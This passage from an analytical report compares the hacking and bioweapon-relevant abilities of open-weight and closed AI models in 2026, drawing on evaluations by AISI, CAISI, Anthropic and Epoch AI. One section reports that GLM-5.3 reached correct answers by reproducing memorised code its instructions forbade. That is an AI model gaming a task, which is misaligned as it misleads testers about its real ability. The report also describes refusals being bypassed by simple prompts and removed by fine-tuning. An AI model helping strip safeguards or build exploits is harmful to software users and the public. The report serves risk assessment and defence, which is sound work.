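The interval is shorter for the hardest operation than for exploit building, partly because a single success is enough to count as the first. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts but built no full exploits in 41 tasks, although exploit building is supposedly easier. GLM-5.3, by contrast, builds full exploits but finishes few long attacks. An investigator therefore can't assume that a model that can do one operation can do everything above it in the table.

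### Known flaws and routine crime

When a software company fixes a flaw, some customers take weeks or years to install the fix. Until they do, attackers can break into their systems without discovering a new flaw.

Open-weight models have caught up with hosted models on the technical part of cyber operations. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5. Z.ai had trained the model for this task by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the score may not reflect its other hacking skills well.

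The work is also cheap. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model in the same family, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model built a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human work, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

Most crime doesn't depend on exploits of that quality. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task holds back most of the criminal economy. He expects a bigger change from teams of agents that criminals run privately on many ordinary tasks at once, with a person checking on them occasionally. If he is right, a large share of AI-assisted hacking could move to private machines even if open-weight models never reach the frontier. The tests of frontier ability would then matter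 mainly for tracing the most difficult attacks.

### Seventy narrow tasks

AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare the new models with those it had already tested. Each model had five attempts at each task.

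The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. However, the set has only eight expert tasks, so a single task can change the expert score by up to 12.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In its own tests, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

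The lag was longer on AISI's simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been at the frontier for hacking even at release. AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer networks than tasks. Its range of four to seven months combines both kinds of test.

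The open-weight models were cheaper on single tasks, as they were in the long simulated attack. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted use. Someone who runs the weights privately pays for hardware and electricity instead, and may pay more per task if the machine is idle most of the time.

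AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, a question that was tested within weeks.

### Kimi K3 falls short

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Chrome. Chrome's developers have worked hard to protect V8 from attack, so crashing it is much easier than taking control of it. The benchmark gives models credit for progress towards a full exploit.

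Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. The difference was larger for the most serious outcome, full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

This gap is much bigger than one would expect from Epoch AI's main index, where Kimi K3 had come within about 5 points of the leading closed model.

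The comparison has two limits. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's overall hacking score also relied on ExploitBench alone, while the testers had results from several benchmarks for the other models. But weighting the benchmarks differently could not change the gap in full exploits, which was zero to twenty.

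At the end of July, only hosted models appeared able to build full exploits of software like V8. An attacker who wanted to build one with AI needed either a closed model or enough skill to finish what an open-weight model had started.

### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the American frontier by about four months.

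CAISI tested GLM-5.3 on four benchmarks and combined the results with item response theory, as it had for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Italian site ilSoftware.it gives three of the scores: 40.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz. These are low enough that a better model could score much higher on all three.

Anthropic's analysis is more alarming. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview 410 attempts each on ExploitBench. It also gave several models 100 tasks from a private benchmark that requires them to take over the running of a program:

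| Model | Full exploits on ExploitBench | Success on Anthropic's private benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, April 2026) | 56 of 410 | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight, August 2026) | 50 of 410 | 4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | No figure | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | No figure | 0% |

The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are too small to show that either is better. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero, well behind GLM-5.3.

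Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open-weight ones are dangerous. But its ranking of GLM-5.3 agrees with CAISI's, and Epoch AI later built working attacks with the same model.

Only closed models could build full exploits of hardened software for a little under five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. This interval measures how long the capability took to spread. The period in which an ordinary attacker could rent it was probably shorter, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview.

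GLM-5.3 is also easier to run privately than Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 160 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of five top gaming cards. A server with eight data-centre processors can hold the weights at full quality. Tom's Hardware says running the model at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. That is true for the extortionist with one workstation, but a criminal group that could never have run Kimi K3 might be able to run GLM-5.3.

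### Safeguards and memorised answers

GLM-5.3's built-in refusals do little to keep these abilities from attackers. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple methods bypassed the refusals 64% to 100% of the time, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic did not run the code GLM-5.3 produced, so the rates measure how often the model complied, and some of its help may not have worked.

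People with the weights can also alter the model so that it rarely refuses. Anthropic did this with about 2,200 GPU hours and $4,400 worth of tokens, and estimates that an experienced group would need around 600 hours. The altered model kept most of its general ability. Its reported refusal rates range from 2% to 6%, possibly because they refer to different sets of questions.

Irregular found a reason to doubt some of GLM-5.3's scores. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the model reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing computer code from memory, which its instructions forbade. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, notes that Irregular saw these violations in tests separate from its simulated attacks.

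Memorisation could still inflate results on ExploitBench, which uses flaws that are already public. A model may have seen discussions of them, or even finished exploits, during training. Mythos Preview may have seen them too, so it isn't clear which of the two models this would favour.

But GLM-5.3 has also attacked flaws that it couldn't have memorised. Working with Anthropic's researchers, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. It also helped find exploitable flaws in the software that controls wireless and graphics hardware. Whether an exploit was memorised matters less to an attacker than to a tester, because a memorised exploit still works against a company that hasn't updated its software.

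### Attacks built from published fixes

Developers of open-source software such as Firefox publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, so anyone who reads the code can learn where the flaw is. This delay is called the patch gap. Attackers used to need considerable skill, or a frontier model, to build an exploit within it.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a closed model, 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built eight working exploits by itself. Anthropic's public models could also build some with their safeguards off, but fewer, so an older model may have been the first able to do this.

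Epoch AI then tried GLM-5.3 on the six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model could use only information that was public when each version came out, and had up to 48 hours per version. It built a working exploit for all six, the fastest in 12 hours. Opening the attacker's web page would have been enough to expose the files on a user's computer, including saved passwords.

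Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, not counting preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research in total, partly to build a realistic test environment and partly on early trials. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers have $100,000 to spend on preparation. But once somebody has built the setup, each further attack is cheap, and a criminal who built one could sell it to others.

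The results also fall somewhat short of Mythos Preview's. These attacks could read a victim's files, which is serious, but Mythos Preview's exploits could run code on the machine. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also relied partly on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make later attacks harder.

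Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 trying to exploit Chrome with GLM-5.3, but failed. GLM-5.3-Flash built its $20.40 Chrome exploit in a different test, in which Anthropic supplied information about flaws that were already public. Epoch AI was trying to break into current releases using what their upcoming fixes revealed. Epoch AI's attempt might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

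The most awkward finding for tracing is that none of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI, including Z.ai, objected. The researchers described the job as a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. The hosts may well have had records of it all, but an investigator would still have had to work out which hosts to ask, because none had noticed anything wrong.

### Long intrusions

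An exploit gets an attacker through one barrier. To steal a company's data or shut down its systems, the attacker usually has to explore the network, obtain passwords and move from one machine to another. AISI's main test of this is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The test has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* identified this kind of attack as the area where the model had improved significantly. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By the time AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3, four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step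 attack, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%, so Kimi K3 could be nearly useless at this or about as good as Mythos Preview. The average number of steps is more informative. By that measure, Kimi K3 is somewhat behind Mythos Preview and far behind the best closed models of July.

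Irregular's tests support the same conclusion. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, partly because it recovered from failed approaches. On the same set of challenges, GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but hadn't solved a single challenge. Kimi K3 solved none of the challenges in a harder set, which tests whether models can find and prove serious flaws.

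GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios differed, but only a large difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap.

Reliability matters more in a real network than in these simulations, which have no defenders. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 30% chance that the company notices and locks the attacker out for good. With a success rate of s per attempt, the attacker's chance of eventually getting in is

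s / (1 − 0.7 × (1 − s))

Against a company that might notice the attack, a model that succeeds on 70% of attempts gets in 89% of the time, while one that succeeds on 10% gets in only 27% of the time, however many attempts the attacker is willing to pay for. Both would get in eventually if the company never noticed anything. An attack that is practical with downloaded weights against a company with poor security can therefore still require a hosted model against one that watches its network.

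AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it access. The freight company might well have such a network. In June 2026, the extortionist would have had to do much of the work himself or use a closed model. By August, he could have tried the attack with Kimi K3, if he could get servers capable of running it.

### Four months or seven

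The published estimates of the lag in hacking ability, most of them from the second half of 2026, lie fairly close together:

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, July | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, four benchmarks, September | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, index of hacking ability, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

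Lyptus Research's estimate, 5.7 months, falls in the middle.

Epoch AI's figure comes from its Cyber ECI, a version of its capabilities index for hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the release of the weights gives roughly February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. So GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI, although it nearly equalled that model at building exploits in Anthropic's tests.

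Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, which probably explains part of this. Such training can greatly improve a model at one kind of task while leaving it behind at others. An investigator who asks whether a downloaded model could have built a browser exploit in September 2026 should therefore look at GLM-5.3's exploits, which show that it could. An average lag of six or seven months would have suggested that it couldn't.

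### Open-weight models in real attacks

In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team documented a real attack that used an open-weight model. APT28, a Russian state hacking group, had sent out malware called LameHug from a compromised email account. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* reports that the malware sent built-in, ordinary-language task descriptions to Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which wrote the commands to carry them out.

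A researcher at MITRE, an American non-profit that works on security for the government, called the operation "fairly primitive" and thought it was a trial run. People had planned the whole attack, and the model only filled in simple steps. Attackers have not needed a frontier model for this kind of work for a long time.

APT28's malware used an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face, an American company that could have logged each request. The case shows that state hackers use open-weight models, but not that they host the models themselves.

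Self-hosted use would be much harder to recognise. If someone had used a private copy of GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox users in October, the victims' computers would have shown an exploit and perhaps a web address, but probably not which model had built it. A low number of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### The case for open models in defence

The same abilities help network defenders. Selected users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search code for flaws, alongside the model, according to an article on traeai. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

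Defenders have good reason to want models they can run themselves. Investigating a break-in involves handling malicious code, which a closed model's safeguards may block, as Hugging Face discovered in 2026. OpenAI's account, quoted in podcast notes from the security company GRC, confirms that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct it with open models before it and OpenAI made contact. Running its own model also lets a security team keep confidential evidence on its own machines.

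A Lawfare article argues more broadly that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer. It argues that efforts to restrict models will eventually fail, so governments should focus on securing their own systems and those of companies.

Even if that is right, defenders don't necessarily gain as much from each open-weight release as attackers do. Ament and colleagues take no position on which side gains more, but their Firefox results show one way that defence can help attackers, who can learn from every published fix where to look. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out, and shorten the wait afterwards. Firefox and Chrome now send updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

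### What remained hosted-only in December 2026

A failure by an open-weight model is only half of the evidence that an operation is hosted-only. GLM-5.3's failure against current versions of Chrome, for example, leaves open whether any hosted model would have done better. The strongest candidates are operations with a success on the closed side and a failure, or a much lower success rate, on the open-weight side:

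| Operation | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing AISI's 32-step attack | Up to 7 of 10 attempts | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 |
| Irregular's multi-stage attacks | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 scenarios | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13, in a different set |
| Full exploits of Chrome's V8 engine | Leading American models: 20 of 41 tasks | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts |
| Exploits from fixes to Windows | Mythos Preview: 8 from 21 fixes | Not tested by Epoch AI |

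Long attacks that must succeed within a few attempts are the clearest case of operations that still need a hosted model. An attacker who wanted a model to carry out the whole attack on a well-defended network probably still needed a closed one.

The V8 figures are harder to interpret because GLM-5.3's come from Anthropic's tests, while the American models' come from tests by AISI and CAISI. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 56 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's setup, so some of the apparent gap may come from differences between the setups. The rest may reflect improvements in closed models since April. Either way, GLM-5.3 can build such exploits, and one success in eight attempts may be enough for an attacker with time to practise in private.

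Analyzing Windows fixes might still require a hosted model, but the main reason to think so is a lack of evidence that open-weight models can do it. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so a model has to examine the finished program to work out what a fix changed. Mythos Preview could do this. Ament and colleagues had not tried it with an open-weight model, but they expect the threat to grow as those models improve.

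The newest strong open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, makes this less certain. Moonshot limited the model's hacking ability before publishing its weights on 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and exercises, and said it did not want to extend the frontier of hacking ability with open weights. On Moonshot's internal benchmark, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these limits.

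That reduction cuts the odds of success by a little more than half, but K3.1 Pro still did better than Kimi K3. Early results led Ament and colleagues to think K3.1 Pro might even be stronger than GLM-5.3 at building exploits from fixes. Moonshot's benchmark uses different tasks from AISI's and CAISI's, so the 81% doesn't indicate how often K3.1 Pro would complete a 32-step attack. If it would do so much more often than Kimi K3, which succeeded one time in ten, then the operation that most clearly needed a hosted model stopped needing one in early November.

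## Biological and chemical weapons: what is known about the gap

Testers can measure hacking ability directly, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers instead ask models difficult questions, or watch beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with a model's help. The best open-weight models now answer these questions about as well as closed models from earlier in 2026. But no public trial has shown that any model, open or closed, can take a beginner through the laboratory work. No one seems to have published an estimate of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones for either kind of weapon.

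The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, as the 1972 convention bans biological ones. Both treaties require governments to enforce the ban against people on their own territory, so they cover a lone extremist as well as a state laboratory, though the two would need very different help from a model.

### When companies began to treat models as dangerous

AI companies define danger thresholds for biological and chemical weapons by how much a model would help a given type of person. Anthropic's third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, is for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make or obtain these weapons and use them (quoted in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*). OpenAI's "High" level similarly covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Both companies have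 a higher level for models that could help experts develop new threats.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry that July, when it launched ChatGPT agent. Google also added precautions in 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains that the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. These dates show when the companies stopped being confident that their models were safe. A model may reach the capability threshold for making a weapon much later, or never.

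In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That result wasn't conclusive, since OpenAI still rated o3 below High.

The results of trials with people also changed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the published trials. In Anthropic's 2024 trial, 30 experts got no significant benefit from Claude 3. A year later, people who planned on paper with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, and people with the smaller Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well.

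### Beginners with a model

Language models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of these tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities.

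The largest laboratory trial found much less benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks imitated making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody received laboratory training except in safety.

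Four people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). With only nine finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which suggests that models helped people get started. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

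The trial ended in August 2025, and the best open-weight models have since scored higher on general benchmarks than the models it used. Its results are probably a better guide to how much help a beginner could get from a downloaded model in 2026 than to what the newest closed models can do.

The newest trial, from November 2026, compared two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the American company tested Beam, its first open-weight model, before releasing it. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already reconstructed. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

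Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

The many zeros are reassuring, but the trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped. It also had no group with a closed model, so it couldn't measure the gap between open and closed models. The one high score may reflect an unusually able participant, and with ten people per group, the share of beginners who could do as well might be below 1% or as high as 45%. That share matters more than the average score because an attack needs only one person who succeeds.

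### Open-weight models on the same questions

In August 2025, open-weight models were still clearly behind. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that these versions did worse overall than o3, which was then almost four months old. They were at most slightly better than other open-weight models on biology.

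Results from 2026 show a smaller gap. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found the capabilities of several open-weight models "quite comparable" to those of frontier models.

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is the closest thing to a published estimate of the lag in biology, but it combines the two fields and doesn't give a specific number of months. It is also unclear whether "a few months" includes the roughly two months between the release of the two closed models and that of GLM-5.2.

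CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models by release date on general and hacking abilities, but not on biology. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right, so a long, confident answer would count as helpful even if it were wrong.

A rough comparison is possible with question sets from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, shortly before its release. Reflection AI later ran the same sets on 13 open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

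| Question set | Score that beats a typical expert | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| Rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

All 13 open-weight models, even gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, scored above the expert level on the human-pathogen questions. If scores like these justified caution about closed models in 2025, they justify the same caution about open-weight models now.

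The lag implied by the table depends on the row. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights about three months after GPT-5.5 came out, and Kimi K3 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on molecular biology. But more than six months after GPT-5.5's release, none of the 13 models had matched it on rare specialist knowledge. These figures are too rough to estimate the lag. Reflection AI used a later version of the human-pathogen questions than SecureBio could have used in April, and it had three open-weight models grade the specialist answers. Changes like these could produce a difference of 4 or 5 points.

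Refusals make the capabilities of closed frontier models even harder to measure. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human-pathogen questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Those questions may have been easier, or the two models may be better at biology than their overall scores indicate.

There is much less evidence for chemistry. Reflection AI gave the models it tested 408 four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. Scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 scoring highest. The test doesn't show whether a model could guide anyone through a synthesis. Each answer is also taken from the model's internal probabilities, which companies rarely make fully available for closed models, so there are no closed-model scores to compare.

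This lack of measurement is common for open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of these models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's evaluation standards, and most met none.

### Why a lag from another field won't do

People often use a general figure for the lag in biological and chemical capabilities. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biosecurity, uses a lag of about three months. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models about four months ahead, but that figure is for general capabilities. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for hacking and warns against applying that estimate to other capabilities.

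Kimi K3 scored about 5 points higher than GLM-5.2 on Epoch AI's general index. But in Reflection AI's report, it scored 50.5% on SecureBio's written virology questions, while GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%. The two models differ by about six answers out of 107, which may partly be chance. Still, Kimi K3 scored the same as its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, despite a large improvement in general ability.

Programming is also a large business, which gives developers a reason to improve their models at it. A computer can check millions of practice attempts at finding a software flaw, which helped Z.ai train GLM-5.3. A person needs days or weeks to test a laboratory procedure that a model suggests, so the same kind of training is slow and expensive in biology. The lag in practical biology could therefore be longer than in hacking, even if the lag on written questions is short.

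### Design models that anyone can download

Some of the relevant software has always been available to download and run independently. Biological design models are trained on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design new proteins and other molecules. University laboratories often publish these models. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a leading protein-design tool, as open-source software in December 2025, and it is about ten times as fast as the previous version.

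Biological models don't have to be large. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked. These viruses don't infect people, and NTI notes that biological models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. Even so, a lag based on chatbots gives no information about the risk from biological models. Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that open tools and data concern her more than drug companies' proprietary ones, though she thought models had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

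A general model may still matter, because design tools are hard to use without training. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can handle the first steps of using them, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. If only a closed model could run such a tool well, the whole job would depend on a hosted model even though the tool itself is free. SecureBio tests this with nine protein-design tasks, but GPT-5.5 refused so many of them that its results show little about what it could do.

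A hosted model can also help build a specialised tool that then runs without it. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes a researcher who used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins and build a system for optimising them. As with the surveillance system in Mali, the provider may have records of the tool being built but not of any later use.

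### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to keep an open-weight model below the threshold by removing dangerous biology from its training data, whereas refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model. A model trained on the filtered data could do well on general benchmarks but badly on questions about dangerous biology.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main test of this idea. Researchers from the University of Oxford, AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI trained several language models from scratch, with and without documents about biological threats. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about such threats and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models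 with other safeguards.

The filtered models had only 6.9 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size, and nobody has shown that filtering works as well on a model as large as Kimi K3. A larger model may work out some of the removed material from the biology left in its training data. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool, so an operator with the right documents might not need to retrain the model.

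Data filtering has not had a real test in the leading open-weight models. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, but gpt-oss-120b still scored above the expert level on the human-pathogen questions. Reflection AI removed pornography and personal data from Beam's training data and plans to filter for particular harms in future models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the human-pathogen questions.

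Some developers of biological design models filter dangerous sequences out of their training data. This filtering may also become easier to undo. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that capable AI agents could help people train such models on the missing data.

### Laboratory skill or better advice

Experts disagree about what mainly stops people from making these weapons. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, emphasises practical skill. He told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. A scientist has to work out why one delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next, and that is hard to learn from text.

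Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too much on this argument. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can complete difficult laboratory work, though it involved a bomb rather than a virus.

The trial by Hong and colleagues may support Imperiale less than it first seems to. Models that did well on written questions made little difference in the lab, but researchers from SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Some participants may have failed because they followed bad instructions. If so, a more accurate model could help even if users' practical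 skills are no better.

The disagreement matters for tracing because it affects where the capability threshold lies. If skill is the main obstacle, no current model can help a beginner enough to make a weapon, and how far open models trail the frontier hardly matters. Provider records would then be useful mainly as evidence of intent. If someone asks a hosted model for help with a weapon he has no chance of making, the provider, and then the police, may still notice him before he finds a more practical way to hurt people.

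If bad advice is the main obstacle for beginners, a closed model will probably overcome it first. Useful help would then be available only through hosted models for a while, and providers' records from that period could be very valuable for tracing prohibited uses.

Trained scientists are a different case, since they can spot bad advice and may manage with a weaker model. SecureBio thought GPT-5.5's reluctance to give practical details probably limits its value to novices, but its high-level planning could help experts. The biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved researchers. In all five cases, the company suspected they had some institutional affiliation, according to NBC News reporting quoted by Common Dreams. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that they hid their location and the purpose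 of their work, which suggests they knew the provider might be watching. Anthropic found them anyway, but it has not shown that they needed Claude or that any were making a weapon.

Biological work is also slow compared with the time open-weight models take to catch up to the frontier. If a project takes two years and open-weight models are four months behind, a scientist could start with a hosted model and finish with a downloaded one. If an outbreak is the first sign that anything is wrong, a provider that deletes prompts after 30 days will probably have deleted the most useful evidence, though it may still have the account details.

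A gap of a few months also helps defenders less here than in hacking, where a software company can fix a flaw within days. In a statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that capable models could help people weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years.

RAND's Guerra points out that attackers still have to obtain materials, test what they make and release it, whichever model they use. Buying those materials can leave records with suppliers, and the United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. If someone plans an attack with a downloaded model, an order form may be the first record that anyone else has.

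## How safeguards and restricted release change the gap

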